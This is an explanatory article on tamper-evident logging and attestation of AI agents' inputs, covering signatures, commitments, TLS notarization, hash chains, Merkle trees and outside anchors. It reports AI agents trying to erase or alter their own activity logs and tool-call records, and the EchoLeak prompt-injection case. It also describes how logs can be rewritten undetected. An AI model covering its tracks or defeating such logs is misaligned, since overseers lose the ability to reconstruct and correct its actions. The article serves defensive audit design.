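# Tamper-evident attestation of an AI system's inputs for review after an incident

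## Why an AI system's own log is weak evidence

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions as well as writing text, such as looking up records, sending emails and making payments. When one of those actions causes harm, reviewers usually have only a log from the computer that ran the agent to work out what happened. With tamper-evident attestation of the agent's inputs, parties outside that computer keep cryptographic fingerprints or signed statements of the information the agent received, and reviewers can check the log against them.

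The host is the computer and software that run the AI system, under the control of the operator (the company or person who put the system to work). The harness is the software within the host that calls the model and its tools. A language model only produces text. When that text contains a request, such as to look up a temperature, the harness carries it out and puts the answer into the model's next input. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls much the same code "scaffolding". Because everything passes through the harness, it is the convenient place to keep a record. The host log is the record of a run that the host writes and stores. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks for building agents, and in all of them the harness was the only writer of the log.

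In a hypothetical case, a cold-storage company uses an agent to release refrigerated shipments of medicine only if the cargo is at 8 °C or below. At 06:12 the harness requests the temperature in one container from a sensor service, an outside firm with thermometers in the containers. The model gets an answer and orders the release. The medicine turns out to be spoiled. The host log has only one line about the reading, which lists the sensor service's answer as 4.1 °C.

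### What a review has to establish

Reviewers need to know what the agent received, what it did, when, and on whose authority. Ordinary computer security already has a similar list in control AU-3, a requirement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on the content of audit records. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* requires a record to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things associated with it.

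Ezell and colleagues give a longer list for an agent: the instructions from the developer and the user, outside information such as web pages, the model's written reasoning, its actions, and the timestamps and identifiers that link these together. For each tool, they add what the agent requested, what the tool returned and any errors. The developer or the operator holds much of this information, which limits what outsiders can work out about an incident. One of their examples is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak confidential data. Public advisories described the flaw but didn't give enough information to explain why the assistant had followed the instructions. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the prompts that followed it and the assistant's outputs.

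An AI system's own log is weak evidence of authority because it can show that somebody clicked "confirm" without showing that anybody had granted permission. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a constructed case in which the agent's log contains such a click, but the server that issues permissions has no permission on file for the email that was sent.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) arranges these needs into a framework of five questions an auditor has to answer: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. A single missing field can make it impossible to determine compliance. If the shipment agent's log recorded that the harness had asked for a temperature but left out the number, nobody could tell whether the agent had kept to the 8 °C rule, however many other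 entries the log contained.

The question about trustworthy evidence comes before the others, since every other answer rests on the record being genuine. Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a record in four levels:

- none;
- append-only, where nobody can delete or reorder entries;
- hash-chained, where a change to one entry breaks its link with the entries after it;
- signed.

Only two of the surveyed approaches offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection for their records. The top of the scale is debatable, though, because a signature's value as evidence depends on how independent the key holder is. If the host signs its own log, the signature shows only that the host wrote it.

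### How a host log goes wrong

According to Zhao, how far to trust a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. The host writes its own log and can change it. The operator can do both through the host, and may be the one under investigation. Financial auditors prefer evidence from outside a company for much the same reason. The log can mislead reviewers in four ways: the operator edits it, an intruder on the host edits it, the agent itself edits it, or a design fault drops entries.

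An operator with administrator rights can change a logged value in a few seconds, and may have good reason to do so after an accident. A dispute over Tesla's data was less clear-cut. In April 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a young couple in Florida and killed one of them. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded its record of the collision to Tesla's servers within moments and marked its own copy for deletion. For years, Tesla told the victims' side that it did not have the data. In 2024, a hacker working for the plaintiffs found the car's copy on a computer unit that the Florida Highway Patrol had kept, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the upload. Tesla then said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

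The judge did not find "sufficient evidence" that the failure was intentional, though she made Tesla pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving the data. The case therefore does not prove tampering, and it concerns missing data, whereas the shipment example concerns a wrong number. But it does show how much a review can depend on the operator. For years the plaintiffs could see only what Tesla was able or willing to find, until the data was retrieved from a copy in somebody else's storeroom.

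An attacker may be able to change an agent's log without breaking in, if the operator installs a malicious add-on. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares agents with ordinary operating systems, which protect their logs with strict file permissions and with files that programs can add to but not overwrite. Most agents keep their logs in a simple JSON text file without that level of protection, and malicious skills or tools (the add-ons that give an agent new abilities) can overwrite it.

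The agent is often in the same position as the add-on. If the agent can run commands on the host that stores the log file, it can probably reach the log. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had sometimes tried and failed to erase or modify their own activity logs in internal tests (The Straits Times, *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*, 2026). Agents did alter some records of an incident that summer, in which a large group of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained tool calls that agents had altered. OpenAI had supplied those transcripts and attested that they were unredacted.

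A design fault can leave a log incomplete even when nobody has tampered with it. In August 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman published an article titled "Copilot broke your audit log". Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a way to get Microsoft 365 Copilot to open and use a stored file while leaving a gap in the audit record of the event. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft reportedly fixed the fault on 17 August and chose not to notify customers. If so, a customer who reviewed an older log would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

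In September 2024, a bug in Microsoft's monitoring software left some customers with gaps in more than two weeks of security logs, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft confirms partial loss of security log data on multiple platforms* (2024). Omissions can make a log misleading even when every entry in it is accurate. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, had left refused model replies out of its record in 19 of 28 runs.

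### Two kinds of corroborating value

The log's 4.1 °C entry for the shipment is, by itself, consistent with a correctly recorded reading from a cold container, a correctly recorded reading from a broken thermometer, or any of the four failures above. Reviewers can't tell these apart by reading the entry more carefully. They need a corroborating value, meaning a value held outside the host that is relevant to the input.

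Suppose that the sensor service kept its own copy of the answer it sent at 06:12, and that the copy reads 9.1 °C. Then the log is false. Something on the host changed the number, and reviewers should look there, at the operator's staff, at possible intruders, at the agent's permissions and at the harness code. (Strictly, the mismatch proves only that one of the two records is wrong. The service has a reputation to protect and could have altered its copy after the news broke. The conclusion about the log holds if the service fixed its value before anyone knew that it would matter, and most of the cryptography in this field exists to show exactly that.)

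Suppose instead that the service's copy also reads 4.1 °C, but a second sensor in the same container, owned by the trucking firm, read 9.3 °C at the time. The harness accurately logged a wrong input, and the agent followed its rule. The fault is in the first thermometer or the service, so searching the host for traces of tampering would waste the investigators' time.

A corroborating value can be the source's own copy of the input, which reviewers can use to check the log, or a separate measurement of the same fact, which they can use to check the input itself. Reviewers can learn little about the log from a separate measurement alone. If they had only the trucking firm's 9.3 °C, they would know that the cargo was probably warm, but they could not tell whether somebody had doctored the log or the first sensor had failed, a difference that matters to whoever has to pay for the medicine.

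The source's copy should match the log to the last digit, and any difference needs explaining. But two thermometers in one container will rarely agree exactly, so someone has to decide how large a gap is suspicious and whether the second sensor's position, such as next to the door, could explain it.

### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A cryptographic hash function turns a message of any length into a short output of fixed length, called the digest. NIST's *Hash Functions* lists the agency's approved algorithms, including SHA-256, whose digest is always 256 bits long. Any change to the message will, with very high probability, give a different digest (Barker, *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)*, an older edition of the US standard). If a third party holds the digest of the sensor service's 06:12 message, and the host later produces a version with 4.1 in place of 9.1, the digests won't match.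 Digests are suited to checking against the source's copy, where the match should be exact. They don't help in judging whether 9.3 is close to 9.1, because the digests of two nearby numbers are as different as those of any other two messages.

A signer computes a digital signature with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, this gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. A person who receives signed data can also show it to a third party as evidence of who signed it. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* calls this non-repudiation, since the signer cannot easily disown the signature later. If the sensor service signs its answers, the host can still delete one, but it can't forge an answer of 4.1 unless it has the service's private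 key.

An attestation is a statement by an identified party, in a form others can verify, that something had a particular value at a given time. A signed message from the sensor service that gives the container number, the reading of 9.1 °C and the time 06:12 is an attestation. A signature over the number 9.1 alone would hardly qualify, since it could belong to any container on any day. The attesting party can still be mistaken. If a broken thermometer wrongly reads 4.1 °C, the service will sign that reading and the signature will verify.

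If something is tamper-evident, later changes to it can be detected but are not prevented. A familiar example is the seal on a medicine bottle. After seven people in the Chicago area died in 1982 from Tylenol capsules that contained cyanide, US regulators required "tamper-resistant" packaging for most medicines on open shelves, so that a breach would leave visible evidence (Federal Register, 1998). That term overstated what a seal can do, and in 1998 the Food and Drug Administration changed it on labels to "tamper-evident" (Packaging Network, *FDA Amends Regs on 'Tamper-Resistant' Packaging*, 1998). The rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires indicators or barriers which, if breached or missing, "can reasonably be expected to provide visible evidence" of tampering.

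Operators advertise tamper-proof logs, meaning logs that nobody can alter. Zhao examines the claim that "our logs are complete and tamper-proof" and concludes that no evidence can settle the tamper-proof part. The host can always overwrite a file on its own disk, but reviewers can detect the change if another party holds a digest of the original.

Attestation does not prevent harmful actions. Nian and colleagues distinguish blocking an action as it occurs, which prevents harm, from being able to check compliance and assign responsibility afterwards, which is where attestation helps. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) acknowledges that in the Hugging Face attack, an external digest of the agents' records would not have prevented their unauthorized messages. The digest could still have made it harder to rewrite the history of whatever the system had captured and stored externally before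 the tampering.

In the shipment example, the sensor service can sign a reading of 9.1 °C at 06:12, but the truck will still leave at 06:13 if the harness passes 4.1 °C to the model. To hold the truck, the company would need a check before the release, such as one that blocks it while the two sensors disagree.

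## Digests and signatures: fixing what a value was

A check before the release and a review after the loss both need a temperature statement that the host can't rewrite. To make one, the sensor service chooses the statement's contents, writes the statement in a standard form, computes its digest, signs it and stores it. The first two steps involve no cryptography, but a mistake in either can make the rest useless.

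### Choosing the fields

A signature protects only the bytes that the signer puts under it. For the 06:12 reading, the service could sign this:

```
{"correlation_id":"release-5521","nonce":"9f3c61d2a8e04b75",
 "query":"container 117, air temperature","source":"sensor-service",
 "time":"2026-03-04T06:12:00Z","unit":"C","value":9.1}
```

Reviewers use the source name to look up the service's public key. The query identifies the container. The unit matters because 40 °F is a safe 4.4 °C, while 40 °C would ruin the medicine. The time needs a definition because a service that answers from stored readings may send a temperature measured an hour earlier. A careful format records both when the thermometer took the reading and when the service sent it.

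The nonce is a random number that the requester uses only once. The service copies it from the request into its answer, which ties the answer to that request. The correlation identifier ties the reading to the release order, so reviewers can find the matching entry in the host log even if the two computers' clocks show different times.

### One value, one sequence of bytes

Hash functions work on bytes, and the same number can be written as different bytes. In ordinary text, 4.1 is the three bytes 34 2e 31 (in hexadecimal) and 4.10 is the four bytes 34 2e 31 30, so their digests are unrelated. If the service writes 4.10 and the harness reads it as a number, the log can end up with 4.1. A reviewer who hashes the log's version then gets a mismatch and may suspect an honest operator of tampering. A dishonest operator could also blame a real alteration on formatting.

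Canonical serialization avoids this by giving each value exactly one sequence of bytes. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, gives rules for doing this in JSON, the text format that most web services use. The software removes the spaces between items, sorts the fields by name, writes every number in the one form that JavaScript uses, and encodes the result as UTF-8, a standard way of turning text into bytes. In the paper's example 4.50 becomes 4.5, and by the same rule 4.10 becomes 4.1. To check a signature, the recipient removes the signature field from the message, puts the rest into canonical form again, and verifies the signature against those bytes.

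The rules do not change text in quotation marks, so if the service sends the temperature as "4.10" in quotes, the zero stays and the digests differ again. Times can cause the same problem because JSON carries them as text. Rundgren and colleagues show how some software converts a time to an internal date when it reads the message, then writes it back with ".000" after the seconds. The signature then fails to verify, even though the time is the same.

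CBOR, a compact binary format, has similar rules. *CBOR Common Deterministic Encoding (CDE)* (Bormann, 2025) requires sorted field names and the shortest encoding that preserves each value. Binary floating-point numbers don't record trailing zeros, so 4.1 and 4.10 have the same encoding. But CDE encodes whole numbers and floating-point numbers differently, so 4 becomes the single byte 04 and 4.0 becomes the three bytes f9 44 00. The application has to choose one type of number. *dCBOR* (McNally, 2025) removes that choice by requiring 4.0 to be converted to 4 before encoding, and recipients must reject messages that break this rule.

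A simpler remedy is to avoid decimals and record tenths of a degree, so that 4.1 °C becomes the whole number 41. (If a thermometer really measures to hundredths, 4.10 is more precise than 4.1, and the format should have a separate field for the precision, because canonical forms throw the zero away.)

The parties can also avoid the problem by keeping the original bytes. *CBOR Serialization and Determinism* (Lundblade, 2026) requires a deterministic form only when the parties each build and serialize the data themselves, instead of passing on the exact bytes that one of them hashed or signed. A harness that logs the sensor service's answer byte for byte therefore doesn't need one. But many programs keep only the number they extracted, so reviewers have to rebuild the message. The CBOR documents are all drafts with slightly different rules, so the statement should name the rules and version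 it follows.

Once a document has a fixed sequence of bytes, its digest can also serve as a content address, a name that anyone can derive from the content. The host log can list the digest of a long customs form while an archive keeps the form, and anyone who retrieves the form can hash it to confirm that it is the right one. This doesn't help if nobody has kept the form. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) identifies an agent by the digest of a document that lists its model, its tools and the means of verifying each. If the operator swaps the model, the document's digest changes.

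### Why a bare digest hides little

The sensor service may want to store a digest of each reading with a third party without revealing its customers' temperatures. A digest can't be reversed, but anyone who has it can guess the input and check the guess by hashing it. There are only 1,001 possible readings from −40.0 to 60.0 °C in steps of 0.1. A laptop can hash them all in well under a second and find the one whose digest matches.

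The other fields add little protection, since an outsider may know the format, the container and the unit. If the outsider knows the day but not the second, there are 86,400 × 1,001 combinations, or about 86 million, and trying them all still takes little computation. An unpredictable nonce would help, but only while it stays secret, and the host has a copy.

The same attack is a concern for TLSNotary, an Ethereum Foundation project for proving what a web server sent. TLSNotary's *Server identity privacy* considers a party that holds a digest of a connection's opening messages and wants to identify the server. If the messages contained no randomness unknown to that party, it could collect all existing server certificates and try each one against the digest.

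The solution is to add randomness deliberately. The service picks a random salt r, say 256 bits long, puts it in front of the message m and publishes the digest of the two together:

c = H(r ‖ m)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". The result c is a commitment. To open it, the service reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute c. A good commitment has two properties:

- Hiding: someone who has c but not r cannot feasibly work out which message it contains, even if there are only 1,001 candidates, because every candidate now comes with 2²⁵⁶ possible salts.
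- Binding: the service cannot feasibly find a different message m′ and a salt r′ that produce the same c, so it can't commit to 9.1 and later reveal 4.1.

Binding depends on how hard it is to find two inputs with the same digest. Hiding depends on the salt being random and secret, and on the digest revealing nothing useful about its input. Robert Hooke made a rough commitment of this kind in the seventeenth century when he published his law of springs as *ceiiinosssttuv*, the sorted letters of the Latin *ut tensio sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"). The anagram hid the law from most readers, but it wasn't strictly binding, since the same letters might spell something else.

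Small errors can undo both properties. The salt needs a fixed length, because the salt "x1" followed by "4.1" gives the same text as the salt "x" followed by "14.1". Each reading also needs a fresh salt. If the service reuses one, equal temperatures give equal commitments, and anyone who sees one commitment opened can guess all the other readings. The service should also sign the commitment rather than the bare message, because an outsider could test all 1,001 possible readings against a published signature of the message.

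The sensor service should also keep the salt, or leave a copy with a third party. If the host has the only copy, the operator can lose it after an accident, and nobody will be able to open the commitment.

### What a signature proves depends on the signer

The service, the host or a gateway (a separate server that relays the harness's requests to outside services) could sign the reading. The signature gives very different evidence depending on which of them signs, even if the algorithm is the same.

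| Signer | What a valid signature proves | What the operator could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor service | Someone with the service's private key signed this reading for this container and time | Give the model a different number, or withhold the signed statement |
| Gateway run by another firm | Someone with the gateway's key signed this as the answer that passed through | The same, or send the request by another route |
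| Host | Someone with the host's key signed this version of the reading | Change 9.1 to 4.1 first and then sign it |

The gateway's statement is second-hand, so it is reliable only if the gateway connected to the real sensor service and recorded the answer correctly. If the operator runs the gateway, the signature may still protect the record from the agent or an intruder on the host, but it doesn't stop the operator from falsifying it.

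A host signature is weak evidence of what the service sent, but it commits the operator to one account. If the host signs a value of 4.1 and gives a copy to an outsider at 06:13, the operator can't change the value to 7.9 after hearing about the trucking firm's 9.3. If the service has a signed value of 9.1 with the same nonce, reviewers have two signed statements that can't both be right.

None of the three signatures shows which number reached the model. The harness can receive a genuine signed value of 9.1, verify it, store it and still put 4.1 in the model's input.

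### False readings, old readings and disowned keys

A valid signature on a thermometer reading doesn't show that the reading is accurate, and signed statements about human judgment have the same limit. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for banks to attest fair-lending figures to their supervisors, has an independent validator sign off on the bank's model. The signature can prove that a separate key produced it, but not that the validator's review was substantive.

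Replay is easier to deal with. Suppose the operator has a genuine signed reading of 4.1 °C from the same container at 03:00 and presents it as the 06:12 answer. The time in the signed statement reveals the substitution. A nonce alone might not if the host chose it, because the operator could present the old answer with its old nonce and claim that the harness had sent that nonce at 06:12. So a nonce protects reviewers only if they can learn from someone other than the operator when the requester first used it. *ZK-SR117* addresses replay by tying each attestation to a particular supervisory period and to a data commitment newly issued in that period, which stops a bank from reusing a favourable result after its model has changed.

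The hardest case is a source that says its private key was stolen. Facing a lawsuit over the spoiled medicine, the sensor service might claim that the theft happened weeks earlier and that the thief could have signed anything. The signature still verifies, but reviewers can't tell a thief's signature from the owner's. An outside anchor would settle the matter if it proved that the statement existed before the alleged theft. If the alleged theft came first, reviewers have to look for other traces, such as the service's own copy of the answer. A contract can help by making the service responsible for every signature until it publicly cancels the key.

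Reviewers also need to know which public key belonged to the service at the time. If the only list of keys is on the host, the operator can replace the service's key with its own and sign anything.

### Proving what a server sent

Many sensor services don't sign their answers. Almost all of them use TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic, but a recording of the encrypted session doesn't prove what the service sent.

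During the opening handshake, the server proves its identity with a public-key signature, and the two sides agree on secret session keys. Each later message carries a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that the sender computes from the message and a session key. Only the client and the server have the key, so the client can tell that a message came from the server. But the operator, who controls the client, could change 9.1 to 4.1 in the recording, compute a new tag and encrypt the result, and an outsider couldn't tell the difference. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares such a recording to a screenshot of a bank balance, which convinces nobody because anyone could have edited it.

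Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019), in *DECO*, solve this by bringing in a third party, the verifier, and keeping part of the key from the client until it's too late to cheat. In one of the two versions they describe, it works as follows:

1. The client and the verifier together play the part of an ordinary TLS client. The server ends up with a MAC key k, while the client has only one share of it and the verifier has the other, so that k = k₁ + k₂. Neither can work out k alone.
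2. To send the request, the client and the verifier compute its tag jointly, without showing each other their shares. The server sees a normal connection and needs no new software.
3. The encrypted answer arrives. The client sends the encrypted bytes to the verifier, which fixes what the client received.
4. Only then does the verifier reveal its share. The client can now check the answer and reveal all or part of it.

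A client would have to replace 9.1 with 4.1 before step 4, when it doesn't yet have the key to make a valid tag. In tests over a wide-area network, the handshake took 2.85 seconds and the query 2.52 seconds. The applications Zhang and colleagues built also generated zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. Those took another 3 to 13 seconds. These delays would be acceptable for a shipment, but probably not for an agent that makes hundreds of calls a minute.

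Letting a client reveal only part of a server's response gives it a new way to cheat, by quoting out of context. DECO gives the example of a bank customer who sends customer service a message containing the text "balance": $5000, views that message in the same session, and reveals only those characters. The characters did come from the bank's server, but they aren't the customer's balance. DECO therefore requires the client to prove where the extract sits in the structure of the page. An agent's operator could try the same trick with a reading for another container.

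TLSNotary works on similar principles. According to TLSNotary's *Introduction*, the verifier helps run the connection without seeing the data. If the people who need convincing can't be present, a notary takes the verifier's place and signs commitments to the data and to the server's identity. The client can later show reviewers selected parts of the data, which they can check against the notary's signature.

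Reviews after an incident depend on a notary, because an accident investigator can't sit in on every session. The operator has to arrange for the notary in advance, since nobody can witness a session after it ends. Reviewers also have to trust that the notary didn't collude with the operator, because the two together could invent an entire exchange. TLSNotary suggests requiring signed statements from multiple independent notaries, so that the operator would have to corrupt several of them. Both systems assume the server is honest.

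TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode* describes a lighter version with weaker security. The verifier relays and records the encrypted traffic between client and server, and the client later proves that its keys match the recording. An attacker who can divert the verifier's connection to a fake server can fool the verifier.

TLSNotary is still maturing. Its main version supports only TLS 1.2, so it cannot be used with services that require TLS 1.3 or later. PSE, the Ethereum Foundation group that develops it, has a roadmap that lists work on TLS 1.3 as paused and a production release for the second half of 2026. In mid-November, the TLSNotary team was still discussing a first beta on its blog.

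Grigor and colleagues apply notarized sessions to AI agents, treating the host as the party that might cheat. They notarize the harness's calls to the model's provider as well as its calls to tools, which helps establish what reached the model. If the sensor service's notarized answer contains 9.1 but the notarized request to the model contains 4.1, the verifier rejects the record because the values don't match. The overhead was typically less than three times that of a direct call. The method needs a model that the harness reaches over the internet, because a model on the operator's own computer has no outside session to notarize. The host can also suppress results, so the guarantee covers only what it eventually hands over.

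### Decisions that others can recompute

Signed statements can also decide whether an action goes ahead. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) starts from how institutions treat doctors. Nobody monitors a doctor's reasoning, but a prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration, each from a separate authority. In the proposed design, an agent can plan as it likes, but only a separate program, the hub, can carry out certain high-risk actions.

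In the shipment example, the agent would send the hub a request to release the container. The hub would reply with a random identifier for the request and a list of the statements it needs, perhaps one reading from the sensor service and one from the trucking firm. Each firm would sign its reading together with its own name, the identifier and an expiry time. The agent would carry the statements back to the hub but couldn't forge them without the firms' keys. Because the hub issues a new identifier for each request, it would reject a reading signed for an earlier one.

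The hub checks each signature against public keys registered in advance, then checks the identifier and the expiry time, and confirms that no statement is missing. It applies a fixed rule, such as "release if both readings are 8 °C or below", only to fields that pass these checks. The hub refuses any action the rule does not permit. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, an agent tries to deploy new software. One service attests that the software passed its tests and that these covered 94.2% of the code. The rule requires at least 80% coverage, two human approvals and no serious known vulnerabilities.

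The hub stores the original signed statements with its decision, and the rule always gives the same answer for the same facts, so a reviewer can run the rule again. If the sensor service signed a value of 9.1 and the hub recorded "permitted", the hub broke its own rule, and the reviewer can show this without relying on anybody's account. That isn't generally possible with a decision by a language model, which may answer differently when run twice on the same input.

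The design is a proof of concept, and Salfeld-Nebgen reports no trials of it. It covers only actions the organisation has designated as high-risk, and it can't check whether the rule itself is sensible. A false reading or a leaked key defeats the check that depends on it. An agent could also split a harmful plan into steps that each satisfy the rules. Facts can also change after a check. If a reading from 06:12 is valid until 06:17 and the cooling fails at 06:13, the hub can still release the truck at 06:16 on a statement that was true when the service signed it. A shorter validity period leaves less time for such changes but requires more frequent requests to the sensor service.

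## Hash chains, trees and outside anchors: fixing order and time

A signed reading fixes what one party stated at one moment, but a dispute over spoiled medicine is usually about a sequence of events. Even if every entry in the shipment agent's log had a valid signature, the operator could delete the 9.1 °C reading together with its signature, swap two of its own entries so that a manager's approval seems to come before the release, or write an entry on Friday and date it Tuesday. It could also show one version of the log to the insurer and another to the regulator, which is called equivocation. Signing each entry separately prevents none of this, because a signature on one entry doesn't cover the entries around it.

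### Linking each entry to the one before

In a hash chain, each entry carries a digest that depends on everything written so far:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is the i-th entry and hᵢ₋₁ is the digest stored with the previous entry. If somebody changes entry 40 in a log of 1,000, its digest and the 960 after it no longer match. Deleting or swapping entries also breaks the chain. The last digest, called the head, therefore fixes the content and order of the whole log.

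Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, used this idea to date documents. Their model was the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert a result later. A digital equivalent could be a service that adds the date and time to a document's digest and signs the two together. The service would never see the document, but it could sign a false date to help a client. Haber and Stornetta wanted a scheme that would make this difficult even for a dishonest service.

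Their solution was to link the timestamps. For the n-th request, the service signs a certificate

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ; Lₙ), where Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

The certificate contains the time, the client's identity number, the digest of the client's document, and a link that repeats the details of the previous request. When the next request arrives, the service also tells the client who made that request. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the next client for theirs, check that its link matches the doubted certificate, and continue along the chain as far as they like.

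The service can't backdate a document, because other people already hold the certificates issued after the earlier date, and those certificates don't include the document. It can't postdate one either, because the certificate would have to include details of requests that haven't arrived yet. It can still fabricate a chain of certificates long enough that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking it.

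Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme that needs no central service. The document's digest seeds a random-number generator that picks k other clients, and each of them signs the digest and the time. A forger would have to find a document whose digest picks only accomplices. If half of all clients are corrupt and k is 40, that takes about a trillion attempts.

A timestamp proves only that a document existed by a certain time, since anyone can have an old document stamped today. The exception is when stamping is part of creating the record. Haber and Stornetta give the example of a telephone switch that can't process a call without linking information from the previous one, which shows that each call happened neither earlier nor later than recorded. A harness that had to obtain a link before each tool call would provide similar evidence of when the call happened.

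### Keys that the host destroys

A reviewer can use a hash chain only with a trustworthy copy of a later digest, and a host that is rarely online may have had no chance to send one out. In 1998 Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, protected the entries on such a host with a key that keeps changing. The host shares a starting key K₀ with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry it computes a MAC, the kind of tag that TLS uses, over the current chain digest. It then replaces the key with its own hash and erases the old one:

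zᵢ = MAC(Kᵢ, hᵢ), then Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ)

An intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds K₅₀₁ in memory. Hashes can't be reversed, so the intruder can't recover K₁₂ to make a valid tag for an altered entry 12. The trusted machine still has K₀ and can use it to recompute every key and check every tag. In the full design, a second key derived from each Kᵢ encrypts the entry, so the intruder can't read the earlier entries either.

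Bellare and Yee named this property forward integrity in 1997. It means that an intruder who breaks in today can't change yesterday's entries without detection. The intruder can still delete those entries, or the entire file, but can't write valid replacements, and the trusted machine will detect the gap the next time it communicates with the host. Entries written after the break-in aren't protected, because the intruder controls what the host logs.

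The method is much weaker against a dishonest operator than against an intruder who breaks in later. The operator could copy K₀ before the first entry and later rewrite the log. Schneier and Kelsey list a computer run by a "marginally-trusted person" among the possible uses, but they assume that the machine destroys its old keys. On an ordinary server, the operator decides whether that happens. The trusted machine could also forge entries, since it can compute the same keys.

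If the host has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted machine, Schneier and Kelsey recommend simply sending each entry there as it is written. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked a hacker through a laboratory's computers in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for a similar reason.

### Checking one entry among millions

Hash chains are slow to check because the host has to supply everything between an entry and a known head to prove that the entry belongs to the chain. Crosby and Wallach calculated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that for a random entry in a log of 80 million, the host would have to send 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB. Their alternative builds on the Merkle tree, which combines digests in pairs until only one is left.

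Suppose the shipment log has four entries: the request for a temperature (X₁), the sensor service's answer (X₂), the release order (X₃) and the confirmation (X₄). The tree is

```
a = H(0 ‖ X₁)    b = H(0 ‖ X₂)    c = H(0 ‖ X₃)    d = H(0 ‖ X₄)
p = H(1 ‖ a ‖ b)                  q = H(1 ‖ c ‖ d)
root = H(1 ‖ p ‖ q)
```

The digests a to d are the leaves. The prefixes 0 and 1 distinguish leaves from combined digests. Without them, somebody could join the digests a and b and present the result as a log entry. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* shows the same four-record layout for Trillian, Google's open-source log software.

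Now suppose a reviewer has obtained the root from an outsider and wants to check the sensor service's answer. The operator hands over X₂ and two digests, a and q. The reviewer then does the following:

1. Hash the entry to get b = H(0 ‖ X₂).
2. Combine it with a to get p = H(1 ‖ a ‖ b).
3. Combine that with q and compare the result with the root.

The digests a and q are the inclusion proof. If the operator has changed 9.1 to 4.1 in X₂, the reviewer computes different values for b, p and the root. The operator keeps the other three entries private, but any that outsiders could guess need a salt.

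Each doubling of the log adds only one digest to the proof. A proof for a log of 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰) needs 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach's format is bulkier, but their prototype's proof for any entry among 80 million took only about 3,100 bytes. The prototype could add 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if another machine computed the signatures.

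The tree also lets an outsider check with little work that a log has only grown. Suppose the outsider kept p, the root when the log had two entries. When the log has four, the host supplies q, and the outsider checks that H(1 ‖ p ‖ q) equals the new root. If the host has altered X₁ or X₂ since then, it can't find a q that works. Here q is the consistency proof, which Crosby and Wallach call an incremental proof. Logs of other sizes can need a few more digests. The proof in their example, from three entries to seven, has five.

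These proofs are useful only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach stress that a host can tamper with the entries under a root if it knows nobody will ever check that root. In their design, everyone who submits an entry gets a signed root and immediately passes it to independent auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. The auditors exchange these roots and demand consistency proofs between them. This exposes equivocation, because a host that has shown two versions of its log can't produce a proof connecting them.

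### Recomputing everything

Hash functions are public, so anyone who controls the host can use them. An intruder who changes 9.1 to 4.1 in entry 40 of a chain can recompute h₄₀, use it to recompute h₄₁, and continue to the end, so that every link in the new chain fits. The intruder can rewrite a tree just as easily by replacing b, p and the root. For a log with a million entries, this probably takes seconds. Signing the root doesn't help if the signing key is on the host.

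*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that moves an agent's permission checks to a separate server, keeps a hash chain of every decision. Its checking function can find the first broken link but can't detect a rewrite of the whole table by someone with enough privileges. To detect that, the operator has to store the head of the chain elsewhere, such as in cloud storage that blocks overwriting. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* likewise argues that append-only logs under the operator's control may reveal tampering but still require reviewers to trust the operator.

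An anchor is a digest held by a party the host doesn't control. If the host sends its current root to the trucking firm at 06:15, anyone who later changes the 06:12 reading will produce a root that doesn't match the firm's copy. Entries made since the last anchor are unprotected, and the time since that anchor is the compromise window. With hourly anchors at 06:00 and 07:00, the operator has 48 minutes to alter the 06:12 reading. That may not matter if nobody discovers the spoiled medicine for days, because the reading will have been anchored by then. But an agent that covers its own tracks could alter the reading within seconds.

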